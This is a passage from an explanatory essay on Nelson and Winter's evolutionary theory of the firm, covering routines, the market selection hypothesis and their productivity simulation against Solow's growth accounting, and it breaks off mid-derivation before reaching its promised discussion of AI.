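# The Routine-Based Evolutionary Theory of the Firm: What It Explained and What It Implies for Arguments About AI

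## What does the evolutionary theory of the firm claim?

The evolutionary theory of the firm is an economic account of how firms behave and how industries change. Two American economists, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, gave it its standard form in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). On their view, a firm mostly keeps doing what it did before. It works by routines, which are regular ways of doing things that persist over time and carry part of the firm's know-how. It looks for better routines mainly when results are disappointing. Firms whose routines earn more grow, and the others shrink or close. Nelson and Winter meant this as an alternative to the textbook theory, in which every firm picks the most profitable course from a list of options it already knows. Winter acknowledges in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that the theory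 has had more influence in management research and technology studies than in economics itself.

### The textbook theory and its list of options

The textbook theory, or static theory for short, assumes that the firm knows every way it could produce and chooses the most profitable one. It also assumes that markets are in equilibrium, meaning that supply matches demand at the going prices and nobody gains by acting differently.

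Winter (1968) gives the simplest version in *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*. A firm turns an amount $x$ of one input into a single output. The production function $f(x)$ is the largest output technically possible from $x$. If the output sells at a price $p$ and the input costs $r$, the firm chooses $x$ to maximize $p f(x) - r x$. If $f$ is smooth, the maximum lies where $p f'(x) = r$, so the last unit of input brings in exactly what it costs.

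Suppose a bakery can make at most $20\sqrt{x}$ cakes with $x$ hours of labour, sells each cake for 6 dollars and pays 12 dollars an hour. Its profit in dollars is $120\sqrt{x} - 12x$. To maximize profit, it uses 25 hours of labour, makes 100 cakes and earns 300 dollars. If the wage rises to 15 dollars, it uses 16 hours, makes 80 cakes and earns 240 dollars. So the theory that firms maximize profit gives definite answers about how they respond to prices, and Winter grants that it offers a convenient tool kit for tracing the effects of self-interest.

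Winter's main objection to static theory concerns the options it gives firms. Other critics often object to its account of managers, who may want a quiet life or be unable to do the calculations. "The deep problem is with the opportunity sets," Winter wrote in 2016, repeating an argument he had made in 1968. Static theory divides all conceivable production plans into the technically possible and the technically impossible. In this theory, the firm knows everything about the possible plans, can switch between them instantly and without cost, and knows nothing about the rest. Winter compared this boundary to a cliff and thought a slope would be more accurate. Plans at the top of the slope are ones a manager can order by number and expect to see carried out. Possibilities far down the slope include using cryogenics to make popsicles cheaper, which a company president might ask his head of research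 about after reading about cryogenics.

Winter's main illustration is a cake. A production function records the ingredients, including the oven-hours and the cook's time, but knowing how to bake a cake means being able to carry out the steps. Two cakes with nearly the same ingredients can require quite different skills. Some of the steps are also hard to write down. It is easier to teach someone to "stir until thick" than to explain fully how to do it. Economists call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully write down. Winter took the idea from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

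In a large company, know-how is spread across many people. Winter asks the reader to imagine General Motors starting to make corn flakes without buying a factory or hiring anyone who has worked in one. Making corn flakes is not mysterious, but Winter thought the company would have more trouble with it than with the technical novelties it occasionally put into its existing products. Whether a firm "knows" a technique depends more on what its own people already do than on what is known elsewhere in the world.

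Winter himself gives a reply to this in a footnote. One can rewrite any recipe as a very long list of ingredients, in which batter beaten for 15 seconds and batter beaten for 30 seconds count as different goods. Choosing inputs then amounts to choosing a recipe. He accepts the point for pure theory but objects that nobody can observe a price for half-beaten batter. The longer list also doesn't settle the original question of which recipes the staff could carry out.

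In *Economics from an Evolutionary Perspective*, Nelson (2017) criticizes standard decision theory for taking the set of choices as given and studying only how people choose among them. Evolutionary economists want to know where the choices come from. This matters most for innovation, because a firm can't choose to make a product that nobody has yet imagined.

### Where the theory came from

In the 1950s and early 1960s, Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon, at what was then the Carnegie Institute of Technology, studied how large businesses make decisions. They found that firms set prices, output levels and input mixes through standard operating procedures and local problem-solving, rather than by working out the best choice in each case. Simon called the underlying behaviour satisficing, which means keeping to the present way of acting until results fall below an acceptable level.

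Winter was meanwhile writing a dissertation at Yale on whether competition would make firms behave like profit maximisers anyway, as Milton Friedman had argued. By his own account, he saw the connection with Carnegie only when he reviewed Cyert and March's 1963 book. Cyert and March had a realistic model of the firm but little interest in the market around it. Winter had a working model of a market, but he had picked its firms' rules for mathematical convenience, and he wondered what would happen if he put the realistic firms into it.

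Nelson brought a long-standing interest in invention and economic growth. He and Winter were colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that got much of its money from the US Air Force, and they discussed the problem there between 1966 and 1968. In the autumn of 1967 Burton Klein, the head of RAND's economics department, came to borrow Winter's copy of *The Theory of Economic Development* by Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who had put innovation at the centre of capitalism, and Winter ended up promising to lecture on Schumpeter. Rereading the book, he found a sharp contrast between managers, who run known methods, and entrepreneurs, who introduce new ones. The lecture became the 1968 paper. An attempt to turn the paper into a journal article failed but eventually led to the 1982 book.

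Nelson died on 28 January 2025 (BETA, *Tribute to Dick Nelson (1930-2025)*, 2025). Martin and Steinmueller, in *Richard R Nelson (1930–2025)* (2025), place him at the centre of the international network that built up the study of innovation over sixty years.

### Routines, search and selection

In the theory, routines are what persists over time. *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of routine in the formal models: procedures that determine how and how much a firm produces with its present equipment, rules for turning profit into investment, and habits of looking for improvements.

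Winter's 1968 paper explains why routines persist. A firm knows a technique when each member knows their own job in it. Members coordinate through mutual expectations, receiving familiar signals from colleagues and responding in familiar ways, so changing one part upsets the others. In Winter's invented example, a small metalworking shop buys a more precise machine of an ordinary commercial type. Defects go up while the operators relearn their jobs. The maintenance man cannot figure out the machine, and one operator, who has lost two fingers, cannot handle the new controls. In another version, a laboratory invents a cutting tool that fits the old machines. Although the tool is newer to the world than the precise machine, the shop adopts it with hardly any trouble because it is closer to what the shop already does.

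Search is a firm's attempt to find a better routine or technique, through its own research or by imitation. Poor results usually trigger it, because a satisficing firm leaves an acceptable routine alone, though a firm with a research laboratory will search in good years too. If the first attempts fail, the firm searches more widely. It may settle for a technique much worse than the best available. Nelson uses "satisfactory" to mean good enough for the firm to survive and for the people in charge to accept, and he warns expressly that this does not mean close to optimal.

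Selection means that firms grow if their routines earn more and shrink or exit if their routines earn less. In the models, as Nelson describes them, each firm begins a period with its equipment and routines, which determine what it buys and makes. The market then sets prices, which determine each firm's profit, and the firm expands or contracts by applying the investment rule to that profit. Search may turn up a new technique, which the firm adopts or ignores before the next period begins.

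A short formula captures the selection step on its own. Let $s_i$ be firm $i$'s share of the industry and $g_i$ its growth factor, that is, its size next period divided by its size now. Write $\bar g$ for the average growth factor, with each firm weighted by its share. The share next period is then

$$s_i' = s_i\,\frac{g_i}{\bar g}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad s_i' - s_i = s_i\,\frac{g_i - \bar g}{\bar g}.$$

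This is the discrete-time replicator equation. A type's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. Fitness here means the growth that a firm's profits allow.

Two firms start at equal size. One earns 10 per cent on its capital each period and reinvests all of it, while the other breaks even, so their growth factors are 1.10 and 1.00. The average is 1.05, so after one period the profitable firm's share is 0.5 × 1.10 / 1.05, or about 52.4 per cent. After ten periods the profitable firm has grown by a factor of $1.10^{10}$, or about 2.59, and the other has not grown, so the profitable firm's share is 2.59/3.59, or about 72 per cent. After twenty periods it is 87 per cent. If a period is a year, a firm with a large and permanent advantage needs a decade to get from half the market to just under three quarters.

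Meanwhile, the average growth factor has risen from 1.05 to about 1.07, although neither firm has changed what it does. The whole increase comes from the shift in shares, which happens only because the firms' growth factors differ.

If the weaker firm copies its rival's routine after five periods, the shares freeze at about 62 and 38 per cent, but the entire industry now uses the better routine. According to Nelson, most empirical studies find that a better practice takes over mainly because more firms adopt it, and less because the firms that had it first grow. This is quite a concession from one of the theory's founders, because the growth and decline of firms is the part of the theory that most resembles natural selection.

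### How far the biology carries over

Evolution in Darwin's sense needs heredity, variation and selection, and the theory has a counterpart for each. Routines preserve a firm's ways of working, search produces new variants, and differences in firms' growth change how common each variant is. Nelson compares routines to genes and firms to organisms, but notes differences. Unlike an organism, which cannot exchange its genes, a firm has built-in means of changing its routines. Firms also have no natural lifespan or size, so how common a routine is depends on the size of the firms that use it as well as their number.

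The theory differs most from biological evolution in how variation arises. Mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, whereas engineers look where they expect to find an improvement, and one firm can pick up what another learns. Nelson therefore calls some of these theories Lamarckian, after the naturalist Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on characteristics acquired during life. The label causes enough confusion that Geoffrey Hodgson, in *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, corrects two published accounts of his own position on it.

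Search can be more deliberate in some fields than in others. Nelson (2005), in *Where Are We Now on an Evolutionary Theory of Economic Growth*, argues that strong background knowledge lets searchers rule out dead ends, tell early whether they are heading the right way, and judge a new practice quickly once it is in use. It also lets them test ideas on models and pilot plants before the firm commits to them. He thought he and Winter had played this down in their early models because they were so intent on showing that effective practice could arise without far-sighted choice.

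How well firms can search for better techniques affects how much selection can explain. If firms could always see the best technique and move straight to it, the market would have nothing left to select, and a static theory would be enough. The outcome would depend entirely on which firms grew if search were wholly blind. Nelson's definition of an evolutionary theory covers the cases in between. It requires some random variation, a mechanism that systematically winnows it, and enough inertia to preserve what survives. He adds that such a theory explains little until its user can say which characteristics the winnowing favours.

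### Three tests of payoff

A theory with this many moving parts is harder to use than static theory, so it ought to deliver something in return. Three questions can settle whether it did:

- Did the theory reproduce a fact that static theory could not?
- Did it predict anything beforehand?
- Does the evidence also tell against dynamic equilibrium theory, meaning later mainstream models with differing firms, entry, exit and innovation, in which firms still optimise?

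The evolutionary theory's best chance to explain facts better than orthodox theory lies in the wide and persistent spread of productivity and profit among firms in the same industry. Nelson says that evolutionary economists expect this spread and that orthodox economists have a hard time explaining it. The early evolutionary models also generated rising output per worker, rising wages and a fairly steady return on capital, but Nelson notes that standard growth theory seems to explain these too. The bakery that cuts its hours when wages rise doesn't distinguish the theories either, since a baker who had merely learned from experience would probably do the same.

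A model gains more support from predicting facts than from reproducing known ones, because a modeller who already knows the facts can adjust the simulation's rules until it produces them.

Dynamic equilibrium theory raises the hardest question. Nelson and Winter argued against models in which firms are identical and unchanging, but equilibrium theorists have since developed models without those assumptions. In Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes's 1995 paper on industry dynamics, which Nelson and Winter cite in *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (2002), firms differ, invest under uncertainty, and enter and leave the industry, while each still chooses its best course of action. Unequal firms and constant turnover are therefore no longer evidence for routines in particular. Winter complains that mainstream economists take credit for findings that fit other theories equally well, such as the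 absence of hundred-dollar bills on the pavement, but his complaint also applies to evolutionary economists.

Optimising and satisficing firms can respond differently to a cheaper technique. An optimising firm adopts it whenever the gain exceeds the cost of switching, whatever its current profits, while a satisficing firm ignores it as long as profits are acceptable. But if an economist sees a firm with acceptable profits ignore a cheaper technique, a defender of optimisation can add a cost for retraining or for the managers' attention that makes waiting the best choice. To rule out that explanation, the economist would need to measure those costs independently, or find out which alternatives the managers knew about and whether they compared them. Data on prices, output and market share do not contain that information.

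## Does competition leave only firms that act as profit maximisers?

Economists have proved only for special cases that competition leaves just the firms that act as profit maximisers, and in other cases they have proved the opposite. The general claim, called the market selection hypothesis, is that firms that fall short of maximising profit will lose money and close, so the ones still in business will act like maximisers, whatever their managers think they are doing. It is economists' standard reply to anyone who doubts that firms maximise profit. If it were true in general, routines and search would matter only on the way to an outcome that static theory already describes.

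### Alchian's claim and Friedman's

The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman usually share credit for the argument, though they claimed different things. Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) argues that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot pick the most profitable action in advance. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and if one action has a higher average profit than another but also a wider spread of possible losses, it makes no sense to ask which one maximises profit. To survive, a firm needs only a positive profit, which it gets by doing better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly.

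Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving, although none of the drivers planned it. If the petrol stations move to another road, the drivers who can keep going will be the ones already on that road, so the traffic shifts even though nobody changes route.

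Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

Besides guessing, real firms copy successful rivals and learn by trial and error. Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best possible action. He compared a firm to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the mound. He also warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms to end up where perfect foresight would have put them.

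Alchian thought economists could predict the direction of change. Suppose one firm uses 10 hours of labour and 4 machine-hours to make a crate of goods, and another uses 6 hours of labour and 9 machine-hours. If an hour of labour and a machine-hour each cost 10 dollars, the first firm's crate costs 140 dollars and the second's 150. If the wage rises to 15 dollars, the costs become 190 and 180. Both owners could truthfully say in a survey that they never adjust their workforce when wages rise, but the industry would still use less labour per crate as the second firm outgrew the first.

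Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. In a passage that Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, he argued that a business prospers when its behaviour happens to match "rational and informed maximization of returns", and otherwise loses resources. Economists could assume maximisation, he argued, because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". Later writers often attribute something like this to Alchian. According to Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian*, he argued that the managers of surviving companies had come close to maximising by luck or by design. But the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), a recent popular restatement, opens with Alchian's own, weaker criterion of positive profits. A firm can do better than its rivals and still fall far short of the maximum, so Friedman's argument needs some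 reason to think that competition brings surviving firms close to it.

### What selection needs in order to favour maximisers

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, criticised Alchian's argument in 1952. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, reports two of her objections: firms acting without any motive would not compete in the way the argument requires, and firms facing uncertainty try to change their surroundings. To predict which firms will survive, an economist would have to trace every reaction to a change and every reaction to those reactions. Penrose thought economists knew far too little to do this.

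In 1957 the mathematical economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that if economists believe in profit maximisation because selection punishes departures from it, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization". A model of selection might produce maximisers in some circumstances and not in others, and an economist who assumes maximisation from the start can't find out when it does.

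Winter began such a model in his dissertation about two years later and published it as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). In Tokumaru's account of the model, firms follow rules for setting prices and output. They grow by reinvesting their profits and shrink when they make losses, until every surviving firm just breaks even. Profit maximisers prevail only under certain conditions.

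Competition can select for profitable behaviour only if firms keep behaving the same way over time. If each firm tossed a coin every year to choose between a good price and a bad one, the lucky firms would grow, but half of them would choose badly the next year, and pricing in the industry would never improve. Likewise, the travellers in Alchian's example show a pattern only because each stays on the road he first picked.

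Profitable firms also have to expand. If the owners of the best-run firm spend its profits on themselves, it keeps the share of the market it started with. Even when well-run firms grow, a steady stream of badly run newcomers can outnumber them.

At least one firm must also be maximising already, since selection can only favour what some firm is doing. In the bakery example from the first section, the best choice was 25 hours of labour, for a profit of 300 dollars. If the only bakeries in town use 9 and 16 hours, they earn 252 and 288 dollars. The second outgrows the first, but neither discovers that 25 hours would earn more. Winter relaxed this condition in a 1971 paper by letting firms with poor profits search for new rules, so the best rule only had to be one their search could reach.

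Finally, the environment has to stay stable for long enough. Winter's model separates a firm's rule from the action it produces. Suppose a workshop's unit cost is lowest, at 5 dollars, when it makes 100 units a day, and competition has pushed the price down to 5 dollars. A maximiser makes 100 units, and so does an owner who has always made 100 without thinking about it. Both break even and survive. If rents then rise and the cheapest scale becomes 120 units, only the maximiser will adjust.

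This is a serious problem for Friedman's argument, because economists mostly want the assumption of maximisation to predict how firms will respond to a change such as a new tax. Selection at the old prices has removed firms that acted badly at those prices, without testing how the survivors would act at new ones. If the new prices last, selection starts again, but even a firm with a large advantage can take a decade to pull well ahead, as in the first section's example.

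### Beating a rival by earning less

A firm large enough to move the price can also defeat a profit maximiser by giving up some of its own profit, if doing so costs its competitors even more. Schaffer made this point in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) and called the behaviour spiteful.

Take an industry with two firms, A and B. The price in dollars is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 dollars to make. If each firm makes 30 units, neither can earn more by changing its own output. But if A makes 45, it earns less than before but more than B.

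| A makes | B makes | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 675 | 450 |
| 45 | 22.5 | 32.50 | 1,012.50 | 506.25 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A's profit falls by 225 dollars and B's by 450 when A raises its output from 30 to 45 units. In the third row, B responds as a maximiser should and cuts its output to 22.5 units. B then earns 506.25 dollars, the most it can earn while A makes 45 units, but A earns twice as much. B can stop A from getting ahead only by making 45 units as well, and then neither firm earns anything.

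If A makes $a$ units and B makes $b$, A's lead over B is

$$(90 - a - b)(a - b).$$

When $b = 30$, the lead is largest at $a = 45$. When $b = 45$, the lead equals $-(a-45)^2$, which is never positive. So a firm making 45 units can't be overtaken, though it may earn very little.

Spite helps a firm only if its growth or survival depends on its profit relative to its rival's. If every firm with a positive profit survives and none gains from being ahead, A gives up 225 dollars and gains nothing.

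Imitation produces the same outcome without spite. Suppose both firms make 30 units and A makes 45 by mistake. B sees that A earned more and copies it. Now both make 45, the price equals the unit cost, and profits are zero. If one later tries 30, it earns 450 while the other earns 675, so it returns to 45. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved a general version of this result in 1997. In his model, firms with identical costs copy whichever output earned the most in the last period and occasionally try a different output at random. If these experiments are rare enough, the industry spends nearly all its time at the competitive outcome, with the price equal to the cost of making one more unit.

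Static theory predicts that outcome for firms too small to affect the price, but here two large firms reach it, though neither is maximising profit. An economist who modelled them as profit maximisers would predict a price of 40 dollars, but the actual price would be 10 dollars.

The difference almost disappears when there are many firms. If 89 firms share a market and each maximises profit, each makes 1 unit and the price is 11 dollars. At the competitive outcome, each would make about 1.01 units and the price would be 10 dollars. So Schaffer's point counts against Friedman in industries with a few large firms, but hardly at all in industries with many small ones, such as wheat farming.

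### Maximisers that go bankrupt

The firms in these examples know exactly what they will earn. In Ulrich Witt's 1986 simulation, by contrast, demand could change unexpectedly. According to Tokumaru, the maximisers earned the most but survived less often than firms with cruder rules, because they kept so close to the ideal size that they had no margin for surprises.

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm that starts with a cash reserve and fails if the reserve runs out. The firm's earnings vary at random around an average. The owner decides when to pay out money and, in the general version of the model, how much risk to take. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest. They rejected earnings as the measure because an owner who maximised earnings would never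 pay investors anything.

The best policy under this definition is to set a ceiling on the reserve. The owner pays out nothing while the reserve is below the ceiling and pays investors anything above it. Extra cash protects the firm against failure, but beyond some point the protection from another dollar in reserve is worth less than a dollar. Since the reserve cannot exceed the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up. The maximiser is therefore certain to fail, and the expected time until it does is finite.

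A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can let its reserve grow without limit, and may never fail. In the simplest case, with average yearly earnings $m$, variance $s$, a steady payout $w$ smaller than $m$, and a starting reserve $y$, its chance of surviving for ever is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}.$$

Suppose a firm earns 10 million dollars a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 million, and starts with 30 million in reserve. If it pays out 5 million a year, it has a 95 per cent chance of never failing, whereas the profit maximiser is certain to fail eventually.

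This may be less of a problem for maximisers in practice than it sounds. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the maximiser in the same simple case has a ceiling of about 36 million dollars and an expected life of roughly 600 years, longer than most industries last. But if average earnings are 5 million with a standard deviation of 20 million, its expected life is only about 20 years. The theorem matters in practice for firms with volatile earnings and thin reserves.

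Dutta and Radner show that investors will limit their financing to profit maximisers only if the market return equals the highest return a firm could offer. If the market return is lower, the owner of an unusually good project can pay investors that return and still have money left for a larger reserve. So if new firms vary enough, practically all the firms still surviving after a long time will be ones that did not maximise profits.

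The proof assumes that investors care only about expected returns, that additional capital becomes less productive as a firm grows, that no activity is free of risk, and that a firm whose cash has run out can't raise more. If owners could refill the reserve cheaply, they would have much less reason to fear a run of losses. A way of running a firm can be best for its owners even if it isn't the best way to keep the firm alive. Investors in a maximiser that fails haven't made a mistake, because they took their money out along the way and could invest it elsewhere.

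### When maximisers survive but the market never settles

Even if only maximisers survive, static theory may describe the market badly. Blume and Easley separate the question of which firms survive from the question of whether static theory describes the market well. Their model has no randomness or outside finance, and each firm has one owner, who spends part of its revenue and reinvests the rest.

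Their result supports Friedman on which firms survive. If two firms have equally patient owners, and one firm never earns a lower return than the other and keeps earning a return higher by at least some fixed proportion, the weaker firm's share of capital falls towards zero. The result requires that the weaker firm's returns don't rise as it grows.

Patience matters because a firm's growth depends on how much its owner reinvests as well as on how much it earns. Suppose a well-run firm returns 12 per cent and its owner reinvests 90 per cent of revenue, so it grows by a factor of 0.90 × 1.12, or 1.008, each year. A worse-run firm returns 8 per cent, but its owner reinvests 95 per cent, so it grows by a factor of 1.026. If they start at the same size, the worse-run firm is about 2.4 times as large as the other after fifty years.

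The result for how the market behaves goes against Friedman. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, one firm makes mainly good $x$ and the other mainly good $y$, and consumers want the two together. Both firms maximise profit within their budgets. If the first has too much capital, it produces so much $x$ that the price collapses, and the firm makes a loss and shrinks. The second firm then grows and does the same with $y$. The cycle never dies out if the goods are close enough complements, which in this example means that a 10 per cent rise in one good's relative price changes the proportions people buy by less than about 4 per cent.

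In another example, with four firms, the efficient ones can disappear altogether. If firms 1 and 2 divided a unit of input between them, they could make as much $x$ as firm 4 does, and 0.76 units of $y$ compared with firm 4's 0.7. They could outdo firm 3 in the same way. But when the goods are very strong complements, firms 1 and 2 die out and the inefficient pair survives. A merger between firms 1 and 2 would reverse the result, because one owner could balance the output of $x$ and $y$. The survival of the inefficient pair requires much more rigid demand than the first example, with the figure of 4 per cent falling to about 1.2, so it is better evidence that a general proof is impossible than that real markets often work this way.

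Stronger selection would not necessarily help. *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?* reports that, in a related model, stronger selection lets an economy keep up with shocks but can amplify price cycles and leave very few firms of the kind a changed environment would favour.

### Whether markets select investors with correct beliefs

In another version of Friedman's argument, outside investors refuse to fund firms that don't maximise profits. Blume and Easley show that this works if all investors can foresee the returns, but then these firms never get funded, so there are none for selection to remove. If investors disagree about the returns, some of these firms may get funded, and whether they last depends on whether their investors go broke.

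In complete markets, people can trade claims on every possible future event. Blume and Easley, and Alvaro Sandroni in a 2000 paper, proved that traders with correct beliefs eventually hold all the wealth in such markets, provided that everyone is equally patient and the economy's total resources stay within bounds. The result holds even if traders differ in how much risk they like to take.

Betting on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time shows why. Anna believes the chance of heads is 60 per cent and Ben believes it is 50. They start with equal wealth, save at the same rate, and each bet to make their wealth grow as fast as they think possible. Ben therefore bets a larger share of his wealth on tails than Anna does, and tails comes up less often than he expects. The ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's grows by about 2 per cent per toss on average, so after 100 tosses Anna will typically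 have about 88 per cent of their combined wealth.

When markets are incomplete, competition can fail to leave only profit maximisers. Blume and Easley describe one investor whose forecasts are correct whenever the economy is in equilibrium, and another who always puts an eighth of his savings into an inefficient firm. The first investor takes over only if he starts with more than about 99.94 per cent of the wealth. If he starts with less, the economy is out of equilibrium and his forecasts are wrong, so the other investor can gain wealth relative to him and keep the inefficient firm going. To be sure of winning, the first investor would have to predict prices correctly whatever everyone else did. Blume and Easley object that assuming such a person exists assumes what was to be proved.

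### Where maximisation is a good approximation

Friedman's shortcut is still reasonable in some industries. Suppose many small firms make the same product with the same equipment. Their owners are equally patient and pay for growth out of profits, earnings are fairly steady, and prices stay stable for long enough. If at least one firm has found the best way to produce, wasteful firms will shrink and the survivors will do what maximisers would do, some by calculation and others by habit. An economist studying this industry loses little by assuming that all the survivors maximise profits, and doesn't have to find out each firm's rules.

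Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, defend the assumption on similar grounds. They accept that firms cannot operate as rational maximisers, but argue that markets favour the firms that best fit their environment, so economists can model firms as if they were rational maximisers. Winter doesn't object to the approximation itself. He compares it to an engineer's shortcut and says a good theory of the firm would tell economists when they can use it.

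Friedman needed a result for competitive markets in general, and the counterexamples rule that out. Blume and Easley's theorem comes closest, but it covers only firms that finance themselves, have equally patient owners and face no uncertainty. Under those conditions, less profitable firms will disappear if they stay less profitable. Prices and output will match static theory only if the industry also settles down, and selection does not guarantee that it will.

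## Did the Nelson–Winter simulation explain American productivity growth?

Nelson and Winter's simulation reproduced the main trends in American output, wages and capital in the first half of the twentieth century, although none of its firms maximises profit. It did not show that American productivity grew this way, because quite different models reproduce the same trends. The evolutionary theory still needed such a result, because economists already had a simple account of why American output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949. That account treated the whole country as one firm with one production function.

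### How Solow measured technical change

That account came from Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 1957. An aggregate production function gives an economy's total output $Q$ from its total capital $K$ and total hours of work $L$. Its most popular form is the Cobb–Douglas function,

$$Q = A\,K^{a}L^{1-a},$$

where $A$ stands for the general level of productivity and $a$ for how strongly output responds to capital. If $a$ is 0.25, 10 per cent more capital raises output by about 2.4 per cent. If competition also pays each input what its last unit adds to output, $a$ equals capital's share of national income.

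The economist Paul Douglas had estimated exponents of about 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, close to the shares of income that workers and owners received. Other economists were so hostile to the work that he considered giving it up. The aggregate production function became a standard tool of macroeconomics only with Solow's papers of 1956 and 1957.

Solow used the function to divide growth into two parts. Write $q$ for output per hour, $k$ for capital per hour and $s$ for capital's share of income. Then

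$$\text{growth of } A = \text{growth of } q - s \times \text{growth of } k.$$

Suppose output per hour rises by 2 per cent in a year, capital per hour rises by 1.5 per cent, and capital receives a third of income. The extra capital accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the growth in output, which leaves 1.5 points. Solow called this remainder technical change, and economists now call it the Solow residual. It includes anything that raises output without more capital or labour, such as better schooling and management, as well as mistakes in the data.

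In Solow's figures for the private economy outside farming, output per hour rose from 62.3 cents in 1909 to 127.5 cents in 1949, at constant prices. He calculated that $A$, his index of technical change, had risen by a factor of 1.809. Without that rise, output per hour in 1949 would have been 127.5/1.809, or 70.5 cents. So extra capital accounted for about 8 of the 65 cents of growth, and technical change for the other 57, or about seven eighths. When Solow divided $A$ out of output, a Cobb–Douglas function fitted the result almost perfectly.

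Solow's result was impressive given how little data he used, but it left most of the growth as a residual. He measured technical change without explaining how firms bring it about.

### An economy without a production function

Nelson and Winter published their alternative in 1974 and made it a chapter of their 1982 book. *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model* (Nelson, Winter and Schuette, 1976) describes the model and its calibration, the choice of numbers that ties the model to real data. In their 1995 survey of evolutionary growth theory, Silverberg and Verspagen credit Nelson and Winter with supplying the formal theory and quantitative analysis that evolutionary economics had lacked.

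All the firms in the model make the same product. Each uses one technique at a time, which fixes how much labour and capital it needs for a unit of output. Many other techniques exist, but the firms do not know what they are. In each period, which stands for a year, the computer goes through these steps:

1. Each firm runs its equipment at full capacity. Its technique then fixes its output and the labour it needs.
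2. The labour market sets the wage, which rises when the firms together want more labour relative to the supply.
3. Each firm's rate of return is its revenue minus its wage bill, divided by its capital. A firm that earns at least 16 per cent keeps its technique.
4. A firm that earns less searches, and chance decides whether it does its own research or imitates. In research, the probability of discovering a technique falls in a straight line with its distance from the one in use, measured by the labour and capital each requires. In imitation, the probability of finding a technique is proportional to its share of the industry's output.
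5. A firm that finds a technique switches to it only if it would earn more at the current wage.
6. Firms invest the profit left after they have paid their investors and lose some equipment to wear. New firms can enter if they have found a technique that earns enough.

The link between wages and technique is the cleverest part of the model, because it reproduces a result of static theory with firms that don't optimise. Suppose a unit of output sells for 1 dollar. Technique A needs 1 hour of labour and 2 dollars of capital per unit, and technique B needs 0.7 hours and 3 dollars.

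| Wage per hour | Return on A | Return on B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| 70 cents | 15.0% | 17.0% |

At a wage of 60 cents, a firm using A is satisfied with its return and doesn't search. At 70 cents its return is below 16 per cent, so it searches, and it switches if it finds B. Its output per hour then rises from 1 dollar to about 1.43, and its capital per hour from 2 dollars to about 4.29. Firms already using B don't change, but they now earn a higher return than firms using A, so they can grow faster. The industry moves towards methods that use less labour, as in Alchian's example of two firms facing a higher wage. An economist who saw only the industry's totals might think the industry had moved along a production function.

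The wage rises because profitable firms expand and need more workers. The higher wage makes old techniques unsatisfactory, so firms search for new ones, and productivity keeps rising as long as better techniques remain to be found.

Nelson and Winter varied four settings: how far from its current technique a firm could search, how much it relied on imitation, how much it had to pay its investors, and whether its search was biased towards labour-saving techniques. They introduced this bias by changing how the model measures distance between techniques, so that labour-saving ones count as closer and firms find them more often.

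### How well the simulation matched the data

The model passed its main test. Windrum (2004) reports in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models* that it accounts for the paths of output, capital, labour and wages in the first half of the twentieth century, including labour's share of output. Nelson and Winter also analysed the simulated totals as Solow had analysed the real ones, and found that a Cobb–Douglas function fitted them closely, although the simulated economy contains no such function.

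The simulation matches only the trends in the historical data. Because every firm runs at full capacity and sells all it makes, the model cannot produce anything like the Great Depression, which falls in the middle of Solow's period. Solow's exercise didn't explain the Depression either. He allowed for idle factories by scaling down the capital stock in line with unemployment.

The model also doesn't explain why American output per hour grew by about 1.8 per cent a year rather than 1 or 3 per cent. The speed of growth depends on which techniques exist and how easily firms find them, and Nelson and Winter chose both. The set of techniques is finite, so growth in the model would eventually stop. Solow didn't explain the speed of growth either, since he took his rate of technical change directly from the data. Nelson and Winter added a process that could produce technical change.

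The simulation showed that an economist can get realistic totals without the production function. This was worth showing because most economists regarded the theory as a collection of stories about individual firms. Whether the result is evidence that real firms behave like the simulated ones depends on how hard the totals are to match.

### Why almost any economy fits

A Cobb–Douglas function fits data from a great many economies for reasons that have nothing to do with production. Every dollar of output becomes income for somebody. If $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the rate of profit on capital, output per hour must therefore equal

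$$q = w + rk.$$

This is an accounting identity, which holds however firms make their products. Now suppose that capital's share of income stays at $a$ and labour's at $1-a$. Then $w = (1-a)q$ and $rk = aq$. Raising the first equation to the power $1-a$ and the second to the power $a$, and multiplying them together, gives

$$q = B\,w^{1-a}\,r^{a}\,k^{a},$$

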